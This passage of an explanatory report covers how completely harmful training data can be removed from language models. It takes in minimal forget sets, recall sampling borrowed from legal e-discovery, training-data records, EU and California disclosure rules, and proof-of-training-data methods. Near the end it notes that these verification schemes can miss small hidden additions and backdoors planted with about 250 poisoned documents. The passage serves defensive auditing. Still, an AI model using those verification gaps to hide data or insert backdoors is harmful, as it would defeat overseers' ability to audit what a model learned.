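Minimal removal sets are easier to study for facts than for documents, because logical rules determine which facts follow from others. In their test of deep unlearning on an invented family, Wu and colleagues define a minimal deep unlearning set as a set of facts whose removal makes the target fact impossible to deduce, where restoring any one of them would make the target deducible again. For example, to hide that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child, one could remove that statement and either the fact that identifies her husband or the fact that identifies Wyatt's father.

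A minimal forget set is rarely unique. One algorithm breaks each line of deduction leading to a target fact by removing a randomly chosen fact, then restores any fact that didn't need to be removed. Repeated runs produced between 6 and 17 different minimal sets for more than half of the facts in the dataset. Removing a single fact could require forgetting more than ten facts.

Removing any one minimal set is enough to stop the target fact from being deduced, so Wu and colleagues score a removal method against the set it comes closest to removing in full. They measured how much other knowledge each method had destroyed by the time it had removed 80% of that set. At that point the method hasn't fully removed any minimal set, so the target can still be deduced from what remains. Removing a fact completely is therefore even harder than their results suggest.

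Wang and colleagues, who removed relationships between Harry Potter characters, choose the set whose removal would destroy the least knowledge. They represent facts as links between people, so a chain of reasoning becomes a path from one person to another. Each link is weighted by the model's confidence in that fact, on the assumption that well-established knowledge is more worth keeping. A standard algorithm then finds the minimum cut, which is the set of links with the lowest total weight that breaks every path.

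The cipher example works the same way if the two manuals are parallel links, followed by a single link for the table. If every link has weight 1, the minimum cut is the table (B). If the table's link has weight 3 because the table is also useful in mathematics lessons, the minimum cut is the two manuals, with a total weight of 2.

For 100 target facts in Qwen3.5-27B, the minimum cut produced a forget set of 236 facts, including the targets. Listing every supporting fact the search found would have produced a set of 616. The table shows the results with NPO. A chain counts as fully broken if the model gets any of its facts wrong, and as partly broken if the model becomes less confident.

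| Forget set | Chains broken | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 target facts | 0.794 | 0.889 |
| 236 facts from the minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.777 |
| 616 targets and supporting facts | 0.965 | 0.647 |

The minimum cut broke most of the chains and did less damage than the full list. The difference was greater on another model, Gemma4-31B-Base. With NPO, the full list reduced the scores for nearby knowledge and reasoning to zero. The minimum cut preserved most of both, but it scored only 0.700 for broken chains.

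Much of the gain on Qwen came from training on more examples. When Wang and colleagues expanded the list of targets to 236 examples without adding supporting facts, NPO's score rose from 0.794 to 0.893, three quarters of the total improvement. Across the five removal methods, longer lists accounted for between a third and three quarters of the gain. Adding the chosen supporting facts improved every method further, but also did more damage to nearby knowledge.

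Some chains can also remain intact despite a high average score. The reference data has about 32 chains per target, so a score of 0.926 could leave two intact, and one is enough to reconstruct the fact. The search for chains was also incomplete. When Wang and colleagues doubled the number of targets to 200, the average score across methods fell from 0.915 to 0.729, perhaps because the search found fewer of the chains for the added targets.

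### The argument that no complete forget set exists

The argument that no forget set could ever be complete usually rests on three different claims: that the set is not unique, that nobody could compute it for a large corpus, and that it would include ordinary science.

There is no unique set of documents whose deletion removes the capability, but this does little harm. At least one such set exists if an untrained model lacks the capability, because deleting the whole corpus would be sufficient. When there are several smaller sets, the developer can choose among them to keep the documents that are most useful elsewhere. However, no list can be called *the* complete forget set, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that a behaviour alone determines S-full, the full set of examples behind it.

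Listing every minimal removal set is infeasible. If a model could learn a skill by any of 30 separate routes, each requiring two documents, there would be 2³⁰ minimal removal sets, more than a billion. Finding only the smallest set that contains at least one document from every teaching collection is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, though *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* reports that modern solvers can solve such problems in practice. For documents, the main obstacle is probably identifying the teaching collections, which the solver needs as input, because that requires training models.

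A developer who wants only one sufficient set has a much smaller task. They can propose a broad list of documents by any method, retrain the model without them and test whether the capability is gone. They don't have to prove that the list is minimal or compare it with alternatives. Retraining is expensive, but the number of runs doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the corpus.

The most serious objection concerns ordinary science. Let K be the documents a developer refuses to delete, such as textbooks and standard laboratory protocols, and suppose that adding data never reduces the capability. If K alone is enough to teach the skill, it is a teaching collection, and every sufficient forget set must include some of its documents. Otherwise, deleting everything outside K is sufficient.

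O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiments left a great deal of science in the training data. For their models, tested on biology questions with answers scored separately, a sufficient forget set didn't have to include most of ordinary biology. This could change with a stronger model or a more practical test. For some capabilities the sceptic will probably be right, and then a developer can only choose how much science to give up.

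### What a regulator would need

A regulator needs a list of responsible documents that is sufficient for a stated test, training procedure and threshold, not a uniquely correct list. For example, the claim might be that models trained by this procedure on the remaining data read fewer than 25 messages in at least 99% of runs. Retraining could show that claim to be false, whereas no experiment could show that a list is uniquely correct. Ghorbani and Zou make the same point about the value of data, which depends on the other data, the learning algorithm and the measure of performance, so needing such conditions is not a weakness peculiar to forget sets.

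Two lists that meet the standard may still differ in how much protection they give. If a developer deletes only B, the model can relearn Vell from one copy of the table, but if the developer deletes all three documents, the model would need both a manual and the table. A regulator could therefore ask whether the skill stays absent after someone adds a few documents of the relevant kind back to the corpus.

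That requirement would also allow for mistakes in the search. A minimal removal set is a poor target for a search that may miss something, because the skill survives if the search misses any one document in the set. A developer who tries to delete all three documents, rather than only the two manuals, can overlook any one of them and still remove the skill.

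## Estimating what a search has missed: the practice of legal document review

For decades, lawyers have had to estimate what their searches miss. In a lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over the documents relevant to the dispute, which may be a few thousand among millions of emails and reports. Reading everything costs too much, so each side searches, stops, and has to justify stopping there. A developer who compiles a forget set by subject has much the same problem.

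The usual method is technology-assisted review. Reviewers label a first batch of documents, and a classifier learns from the labels and ranks the rest. The reviewers then label the next few hundred from the top of the ranking, and the classifier retrains and ranks again. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) describes two versions of this process. A "one-phase" review repeats the cycle until the team decides to stop. In a "two-phase" review, the team stops training earlier and uses the final classifier to choose documents for a second, often cheaper, team to read. Relevant documents become rarer further down the ranking, but the team can't tell from that alone how many are left.

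### Lawyers who thought they had found most of the evidence

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) describes a test of a search in a real lawsuit. Two defence lawyers, helped by two paralegals, searched just under 40,000 documents with STAIRS, an IBM program that finds documents containing chosen words. The lawyers wanted at least 75% of the relevant documents for each request, and the searching continued until they stated in writing that they were satisfied.

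For 40 requests, Blair and Maron then drew random samples from parts of the remaining collection that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. The lawyers judged the sampled documents without knowing that the searches had missed them. On average, the searches found 20% of the relevant documents. The best found 78.7% and the worst 2.8%. These figures are upper limits because the samples covered only part of the remaining collection.

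The lawyers saw only what the search returned, and 79% of that was relevant, so the results looked good. The missed documents used other words. One request concerned an accident, but people who might be to blame for it called it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". Another search began with three key terms, and Blair and Maron later found 26 more that led to relevant documents. They spent over 40 hours tracing the alternative names of one technical system before they ran out of time.

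Modern classifiers depend less on exact words, so the 20% figure doesn't show how well they perform. A blocklist like the one O'Brien and colleagues used to filter biology text is closer to the 1985 search, although its 6,178 terms cover far more wording than a lawyer's query. People who see only the documents that either kind of search returns can't tell how many it missed.

### Recall, prevalence and elusion

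Suppose a collection holds N documents, of which R are relevant. A search discards U documents, and M of those are relevant. Then

recall = (R − M) / R

prevalence = R / N

elusion = M / U

Recall means the same here as in the tests on planted data. Prevalence is the share of documents in the collection that are relevant, and elusion is the share of documents the search discarded that are relevant.

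A search can have low elusion and still miss most of the relevant documents. Suppose a million documents include 1,000 relevant ones, and a search returns 10,000 documents, of which 200 are relevant. Elusion is 800 in 990,000, or 0.08%, but recall is only 20%.

Early legal reviews often checked elusion with a sample of 2,399 discarded documents. Yang and colleagues describe an "odd fixation" on this number, and explain that a sample of that size is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. But two percent of the 990,000 discarded documents is 19,800, far more than the 1,000 relevant documents in the example. A sample of 2,399 would contain about two of the 800 missed documents on average, and none 14% of the time.

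Teams often stop if such a sample contains nothing relevant. Otherwise, they continue the review and draw another sample later. Lewis, Yang and Frieder point out in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) that this biases the result, because a team that keeps testing is likely to stop on a lucky sample. If each of five samples has a 14% chance of containing nothing relevant, the chance that at least one does is 53%.

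Checking repeatedly against a single sample causes a similar bias. Suppose a team wants 50% recall, draws ten relevant documents at random, and stops as soon as the review has found five of them. On average, the review will have found only about 45% of all the relevant documents.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Lewis and colleagues devised a rule that avoids this bias:

1. Reviewers label documents drawn at random from the whole collection until they have r relevant ones.
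2. The team chooses a recall target t and a confidence level, such as 95%, and calculates j, the number of the r documents that the review must find.
3. The team conducts the review by any method and in any order, and notes when it reaches each of the r documents.
4. The team stops when it reaches the jth.

For 95% confidence, j is the smallest whole number that satisfies

Σ binom(r, k) tᵏ (1 − t)ʳ⁻ᵏ ≥ 0.95, summed from k = 0 to j − 1

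This works because each sampled document has a probability of about t of being in the first fraction t of the relevant documents that the review would find. The review stops too early only if at least j of the r sampled documents are in that fraction, and the formula keeps the probability of that to 5% or less. The team fixes j in advance, so it can't stop on a lucky result.

The table shows the rule for a recall target of 80%.

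| Relevant documents in the sample | Number the review must find | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 30 | 28 | 93% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

Every row gives the same guarantee, but with a smaller sample the review usually exceeds its recall target by more. Lewis and colleagues treat the extra recall as a waste of money, and note that a party required to give an opponent 80% of the relevant documents may not want to hand over 90%. A developer who wants to delete a skill would welcome the additional documents, as long as the search didn't also include too much harmless text.

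Small samples are also sensitive to labelling mistakes. If the review must find all 14 documents and a reviewer has wrongly labelled one of them relevant, the team may have to read almost the whole collection to find it.

### How many documents someone would have to read

The calculation is simplest when the search has found all n relevant documents in the sample. If its recall were below t, the probability of this would be less than tⁿ, so 95% confidence that recall is at least t requires tⁿ to be below 0.05. For 80% recall, the sample must contain at least 14 relevant documents, because 0.8¹³ is 0.055 and 0.8¹⁴ is 0.044.

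| Recall to certify | Relevant documents needed | Documents to read at a prevalence of 1 in 100 | Documents to read at a prevalence of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 1,400 | 1.4 million |
| 90% | 29 | 2,900 | 2.9 million |
| 99% | 299 | 29,900 | 29.9 million |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 299,500 | 299.5 million |

Reading 29.9 million documents at one minute each would take about 250 people a full year. Legal collections usually have a much higher proportion of relevant documents. In one recent study 7.3% were relevant, and at that prevalence a sample of about 4,100 documents would be enough to certify 99% recall.

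No sample size in this calculation is large enough to establish 100% recall, because 1ⁿ is always 1. A reviewer would have to read 95% of the discarded documents to be 95% confident that the search had missed none, and all of them to be certain.

Sampling only where relevant documents seem likely would reduce the work. Blair and Maron did this because prevalence was below 2% for most of their requests, but they then couldn't say how many relevant documents lay elsewhere. For a forget set, it is most important to check the places where nobody expects to find relevant documents.

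### What courts accept

Courts require a search to be reasonable, and a reasonable search can be far from complete. According to Decover's *Generative AI*, a US judge ruled in 2008 that the side producing the documents must prove its method was reasonable, and that an undocumented keyword search with no sampling or quality checks can't meet that burden. In 2012 another judge approved computer-assisted review for appropriate cases.

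Reasonableness depends partly on proportionality, which means weighing the value of finding more documents against the cost and burden of finding them. A team can therefore stop before it has found every relevant document. A stated target can still be binding, and Lewis and colleagues cite an antitrust case over air travel as an example of courts penalising parties that miss their targets.

The law is less settled on language models. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) says that no authority has yet declared it reasonable to use generative AI to decide which documents a party must hand over.

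### Reviewers who disagree

Recall is always measured against someone's labels. In June 2026, Robert Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave compared two reviews of 45,004 documents from an archive about the opioid industry. In one, a language model labelled every document according to a lawyer's written instructions. In the other, an older classifier ranked the documents and a team of junior lawyers decided which were relevant. An expert labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant. Measured against those labels, the language model achieved 88% recall and the older process 64%.

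Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, argue that these figures aren't comparable, because the junior lawyers could reject documents in one process but not in the other. When Cormack and Grossman applied the lawyers' decisions to both, recall was 59.5% for the language model and 64% for the classifier; when they ignored those decisions in both, it was 88% and 97.2%. The classifier's 97.2% is less impressive because it had selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents. Cormack and Grossman also report that an older method of their own, trained on 2,000 of the lawyers' labels, did about as well as the language model.

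Much of the original gap therefore came from disagreement between people. The junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those the lawyers considered relevant. Cormack and Grossman measure agreement by overlap, the number of documents both reviewers mark as relevant divided by the number that at least one marks as relevant. The overlap between the junior lawyers and the expert was 0.32. In earlier studies, overlap ranged from 0.16 to 0.35 between professional reviewers, and from 0.60 to 0.81 when the same expert judged the same documents twice.

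Even the expert's labels were open to question. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a follow-up on documents that the expert had rejected but the language model had marked relevant. Keeling's team showed him the model's reasons, and he changed his mind about ten documents and called six more borderline. If those ten really were relevant, his original labels had missed at least 12% of the relevant documents. But a fluent argument may have persuaded him wrongly. The researchers didn't ask a second expert, or test whether the model's arguments could also lead him to reject documents he had accepted.

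Cameron considers it more important that the older process's standard quality check gave a recall of 100% when the true figure was 64%. The check sampled only the documents that the process had set aside, so it couldn't detect relevant ones that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. The same mistake is possible with the weaker of O'Brien and colleagues' two filters, because a sample of only the documents the blocklist didn't flag would miss any hazardous ones that it flagged and the classifier then released.

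### Language models as reviewers

People can't read 30 million documents to check one forget set, so a language model would have to judge most of them. Researchers are still studying how its mistakes differ from human ones. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Craswell and Clarke, 2025) released 42 sets of relevance labels that eight teams produced with language models, partly so that others could look for systematic biases. As its title indicates, *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) deals with one kind of error, which is labelling an irrelevant document as relevant. In a forget set, that error would delete harmless text, and the opposite error would leave hazardous text in the corpus.

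Errors matter more when relevant documents are rare. Suppose a model reads 30 million documents, 300 of them relevant, and wrongly marks one in every 10,000 harmless documents as relevant. It will mark about 3,000 harmless documents, ten times the number of relevant ones. An expert could recheck the marked documents in a few weeks, but wouldn't see any relevant ones the model had missed.

Those failures are especially misleading if the same model, or a similar one, also conducted the search. It will tend to overlook the same documents when compiling the forget set and when labeling the sample, so the measured recall will be too high.

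### The recall of a real filter

O'Brien and colleagues report that their blocklist caught 98.02% of the relevant documents in one test and 98.21% in another, and conclude that it probably caught the vast majority of such documents in the corpus.

The first test used 9,782 relevant documents. A quarter were research papers from WMDP's biology forget set, held out from the papers that supplied the terms. The rest were versions of those held-out papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. The second test added 1,027 web pages that another language model had judged relevant. Those pages all came from documents the blocklist had already flagged, so it couldn't have missed any of them. Consistent with this, the percentage from each test corresponds to about 194 missed documents.

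The 98% therefore measures how well the blocklist finds papers, and rewritten versions of papers, from the literature its terms came from. O'Brien and colleagues added the rewritten versions because they acknowledge that relevant knowledge could appear in many other forms. But a lecture adapted from a paper probably keeps most of the paper's technical terms, unlike a forum post written in slang. Recall on web pages could be high, but this test doesn't measure it.

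A random sample of the documents the blocklist left alone would be better evidence. The main training corpus had about 410 million documents, and roughly 375 million remained after filtering. If a sample of n discarded documents contains nothing relevant, then with 95% confidence the number missed is at most about

3U / n

This limit doesn't depend on prevalence. It applies to the number of missed documents rather than their share, and the number is more useful when a few hundred documents may be enough to teach a behaviour. A small team could read a sample of about 11,000 documents, and finding nothing relevant in it would rule out more than 100,000 missed documents. To rule out more than 100, the sample would need to be about 11 million.

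### What sampling can certify about a forget set

Legal sampling works because a reviewer can judge a document's relevance by reading it. The same method can estimate topical completeness, once someone has written down what counts as the subject. It can't estimate causal completeness, because a reviewer can't tell from reading a document whether it contributed to the capability. In the cipher example, a search with a certified recall of 100% for documents about Vell could still miss the schoolbook chapter on letter frequencies.

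Retraining without each sampled document is impractical, so a developer could label the sample with influence scores instead. But the result would show only that the search agrees with the attribution method, and the two might share errors.

In a lawsuit, many documents describe the same events, so the other side can probably argue its case even if the search misses some of them. But if the search for a forget set misses a document that repeats a deleted one, the model can still learn the same thing from the missed one. A level of recall that is reasonable in court may therefore be far too low for removing a skill.

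Sampling can support a claim such as "with 95% confidence, the forget set contains at least 99% of the documents in the corpus that these reviewers would judge to be about Vell under this written definition." The claim needs to specify the reviewers because another competent team might disagree about many of the documents.

Sampling is at least as useful for showing that a forget set is incomplete. Even one missed document in the sample disproves a claim to have found everything on the subject, and its wording may help find others, as it did for Blair and Maron. But once the developer has improved the search, testing it on the same sample would give too favourable a result. An outside auditor could draw a new sample from the whole corpus and keep it from the developer until the new forget set is final.

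## The records needed to know what a model was trained on

An auditor can draw a sample from a corpus only if the developer has kept it. A list of web addresses is a poor substitute, because pages change and disappear, and because the model trained on the text left after cleaning. If the cleaning software had removed the tables from the Vell manual, for example, someone reading the manual on the web today would wrongly assume the model had seen them.

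### What a developer would have to keep

The table lists the main records and the sense of completeness that each helps to check.

| Record | What it makes possible | Sense of completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text after cleaning and deduplication | Searching, computing gradients, retraining | All three |
| Order of documents and number of repeats | Repeating part of a run, estimating a document's effect on this model | Causal |
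| Mixture weights (how heavily training drew on each source) | Retraining on the same balance of text | Causal, sufficient |
| Checkpoints | Estimating influence partway through training, retraining from there | Causal, sufficient |
| Fine-tuning data | Searching and repeating the later stages | All three |
| Synthetic text, with its prompts and the model that wrote it | Following a skill back to another model | Causal |
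| Reinforcement-learning tasks, graders and attempts | Repeating the practice with some tasks left out | Causal, sufficient |
| Code, settings and random seeds | Training again in the same way | Causal, sufficient |

Topical completeness requires the least detailed records, since anyone with the text from every training stage can search and sample it. To test whether a forget set is sufficient, a developer needs enough records to retrain the model without it, though the new run can use a different random order. Causal completeness requires the most detailed records, because attribution methods estimate how a document affected one particular model. MAGIC works backwards through the model's training updates, so it requires a record of their order. Nadkarni and colleagues could replace the documents in one stretch of OLMo's training only because they knew which documents the model was trained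 on during that stretch.

Small gaps in the records can spoil an investigation. Nautiyal had to score newly generated attempts because the logs didn't contain the original ones.

Secrecy and legal risk seem more likely than storage limits to be the main reasons for not keeping or sharing training data. At four bytes per token, Beam's 13.7 trillion distinct tokens would take up about 55 terabytes, which would fit on a few large hard disks. A full checkpoint of a model with 8 billion weights, including two running averages that the training software keeps for each weight, takes about 96 gigabytes, so a hundred would add less than 10 terabytes.

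### What the European Union requires

The European Union's AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose AI models, which include large language models, to publish a summary of the content used to train each model. Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form's first part covers the provider, the model, and the types and rough quantities of content. The second covers sources, including public and private datasets, scraped web pages, user data and synthetic data. The third covers copyright and the removal of illegal content.

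For scraped data, the European Commission requires the names of the crawlers, the dates of collection, a description of the content and a list of the top 10% of domains. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large developer that scraped three million domains would name 300,000 and leave out 2.7 million. The omitted domains could easily include a small forum with forty pages of specialised laboratory advice. Even if the forum were listed, nobody could tell from the list which of its pages the model trained on or how often.

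Providers must publish the summary by the time they release the model in the EU and update it at least every six months if further training changes its content. For models released before 2 August 2025, they have until 2 August 2027. If information about one of these older models is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve, the provider can explain the gap in the summary instead of reconstructing the records.

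A company that modifies someone else's model only has to describe the data it added and refer readers to the original model's summary. If the original developer hasn't published that summary, most of the corpus is left undescribed.

The Act also requires more detailed technical documentation, which isn't public. Under Article 53 and Annex XI, providers must keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, on request. The documentation must describe the type and provenance of the data, how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned it, and the number of data points. Some open-source models are exempt from documentation duties, but Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that the exemption doesn't apply to models the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

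These provisions cover descriptions of the corpus and don't require the provider of a general-purpose model to keep the corpus, its order or the model's checkpoints. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years, so a company could still have the description of a corpus a decade after deleting the corpus.

### What California requires

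California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) reproduces the text, which requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets covering at least twelve items. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, the collection period, when the developer first used each dataset, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law counts fine-tuning as training, so it covers some data that a description of pretraining would omit. It doesn't require anyone to list the documents or keep the data.

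The law also lacks a specific penalty, according to Mondaq, which reports that xAI sued to challenge it shortly before it took effect.

### How developers have complied

Mondaq reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published California disclosures by the deadline. The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes OpenAI's as a short summary. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's as broad descriptions that stop well short of details about individual datasets. These disclosures may well satisfy the law, which requires only a high-level summary.

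Compliance with the EU's rule was worse, at least at first. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for published summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that Microsoft hadn't labelled as a summary under the Act. They scored all five documents on up to 242 points, covering transparency and usefulness to someone enforcing their rights.

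| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik (SpeakLeash) | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3% | 24.5% |

In the Phi-4 document, the response to a question about whether Microsoft had used public data was that the company follows all relevant laws on personal information. Bielik shows the problem with modified models. Its developers filled in most of the form, but they had built it on a Mistral model, and Blankvoort and colleagues couldn't find Mistral's summary for that model.

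A high score means the developer completed the form well, which is much easier than providing enough information to trace a capability. Bria scored well partly because it reported using only licensed data, for which the form requires little detail.

The same researchers' commentary that March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), suggested that large companies were taking advantage of a delay in enforcement. The duty to publish began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for ignoring it until 2 August 2026. Fines can now reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Later in August 2026, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies, but Arab48 reports that these concerned safety and security measures. The missing summaries may have been published since the January search.

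Both laws mostly require descriptions of data, so better compliance wouldn't solve the main problem. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such descriptions from access to the data, which can take three forms. An outsider might be able to ask whether a particular document is in the corpus, see part of the corpus, or see all of it. Asking about particular documents would let an auditor check a list of suspected sources but not discover new ones. Only access to the whole corpus would let the auditor draw the random samples needed to estimate recall.

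Shen and colleagues also point out that outsiders can hardly check these descriptions using the model alone. A model may have learned from a document without being able to reproduce it, and the same text may appear in several sources. Attribution can sometimes reveal a dataset that the developer failed to report, but only if the person checking knows which dataset to test for.

### Laws that require deletion

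Privacy and copyright law often push developers to delete data. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to be forgotten and limits how long organisations may keep personal data. In Bartz v. Anthropic, authors sued over books that the company had downloaded from pirate libraries. In a settlement announced in 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and to destroy the downloaded files.

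Destroying training files doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on them, and it makes it harder to find out what the model learned from them. An investigator can no longer search the text, calculate its influence or retrain with only part of it removed. Destroying files is a natural remedy for authors whose work a company copied without permission. Published books usually survive elsewhere, so a list of titles and editions would let an auditor rebuild much of the collection, but a private message or a post on a closed forum may have no other copy.

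For each deleted file, a developer could keep a hash, which is a short string calculated from the file's contents. Anyone who later obtained an identical copy could confirm that the model had trained on it. But nobody can recover the text from a hash, and a copy that differs by one character won't match.

Another option is to score the documents before deleting them, but the scores would only help with questions already asked. Keeping TrackStar's compressed gradients could help with later questions too. But at two bytes per number, each gradient would take up about 75 times as much space as its source passage, and a court might regard the gradient as derived from the deleted work.

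A sealed archive that only a court or auditor could open would preserve much more, if the law allowed it. Such an archive is most needed for hazardous capabilities, but it is also riskiest there, because anyone who stole a complete forget set for a dangerous skill would have the most useful material on it, already sorted.

### Proving which data produced a model

Records are only useful if they are accurate, and a developer could hand over a corpus with the embarrassing documents removed. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a "proof of training data", a procedure for convincing an outside verifier that a particular dataset produced a particular model. It works as follows:

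1. Before training, the developer hashes every document, joins the hashes to a number r of their choice, and hashes the result. This gives a seed, s = H(H(d₁) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r), where H is the hash function and ∘ joins strings together.
2. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one character in one document would produce a completely different order, so the developer can't swap documents afterwards and keep the same training run.
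3. The developer trains the model and saves a checkpoint after each segment of the data.
4. The verifier receives the data, code, settings and checkpoints, and recalculates the seed, the starting weights and the order.
5. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint shows signs of training on the segment before it.
6. The verifier retrains a few segments, especially any in which the weights moved unusually far, and compares the results with the saved checkpoints.

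The fifth step relies on short-term memorisation. For a document d and weights W, let

M(d, W) = (average error on documents held out of training) − (error on d)

Choi and colleagues found that M is usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d, then gradually falls. This pattern is missing if a developer has invented a checkpoint. Testing 1% of the documents is enough to see the pattern. The checks other than retraining use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

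The procedure is much better at detecting documents the developer falsely claims to have used than documents it has hidden. The memorisation test can't find hidden documents, because the verifier doesn't have them to test. Retraining a segment can expose them, but only if the verifier chooses the segment in which they were used. In the main experiment, a model with 124 million weights was trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, divided into 18 segments. If a developer hid extra data in one segment without causing a noticeable jump in the weights, a verifier who retrained three segments at random would have a one in six chance of choosing it.

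Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and can't yet detect inserted backdoors. This is a serious weakness, since 250 documents were enough to insert the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the developer can't hash the data in advance because the model generates it during training.

### Checking individual updates

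In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) try to catch hidden data by recording every update as it happens. Each record contains fingerprints of the data, the weights before and after the update, and the optimiser's internal state. Software signs the records and links them in a chain, so altering one later would break the chain. To fingerprint the weights with little computation, the software multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrower matrix and hashes the result. Changing even a few weights would almost certainly change the fingerprint.

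The software then picks about 1% of the updates at random and runs them again. If the developer added undeclared documents to an update, rerunning it on the declared data gives different weights. When k updates are false, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99ᵏ

The chance of detection would be 92% if a developer spread 250 hidden documents over 250 updates, but only 1% if all 250 went into a single update. However, one update might not teach the model anything lasting. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection at the levels of hidden data that earlier studies found sufficient for poisoning, but they spread the hidden data evenly through training.

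They ran the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. On the largest, it slowed training by at most 19% and used at most 11% more memory. That model is larger than those Choi and colleagues tested, but far smaller than the leading commercial models. The practical version also relies on an obfuscated program running on the developer's own machines, and assumes the developer can't forge the program's behaviour. A stronger version would replace this program with cryptographic proofs, but these take more computation.

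Choi and colleagues' verifier has to see the developer's data. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) avoid this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. A developer could prove, for example, that none of the documents on an auditor's list was in the corpus. They ran their system only on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems. The developer also has to keep the data to answer new questions, so this method doesn't resolve the conflict with deletion laws.

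None of these methods can show what the model learned from the data. A perfect proof for the cipher example would show that the model trained on the ten listed documents and nothing else, but not that the schoolbook chapter on letter frequencies helped it to read Vell. Proofs are more useful for checking sufficiency. A developer who claims to have retrained without a forget set could prove that those documents were absent, and a separate test could show whether the skill was gone. But a proof that one manual was absent wouldn't rule out a reworded copy.

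### What outsiders can do with open records

Most people outside a model's developer have no records of its training data to check. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found "significant and systemic opacity" about training data at almost all developers. The main exceptions are open research projects such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo.

Much of the best evidence on tracing capabilities, including studies by Matlin and colleagues and by Nadkarni and colleagues, depends on OLMo's public records. Choi and colleagues could test their memorisation check on Pythia, a family of models they hadn't trained, because its developer, EleutherAI, had published the exact order of the training data. The Allen Institute also offers OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages in OLMo's training data that match parts of its answers word for word. Investigators can start from these matches,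 though a match doesn't prove that the model learned the answer from that passage.

Open records also make negative results easier to interpret. When OLMo kept facts after Nadkarni and colleagues had replaced the obvious sources, other researchers could search the earlier training data for sources the team had missed. With a closed model, outsiders couldn't tell whether the developer had removed the obvious sources.

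Publishing a corpus makes its hazardous documents available to everyone, and may be illegal if it contains private or copyrighted material. An auditor could run most of the same searches and retraining experiments on a sealed copy, given enough computing power. Developers would have to keep the corpus and let the auditor use it, which neither the EU's rules for general-purpose models nor AB 2013 requires.
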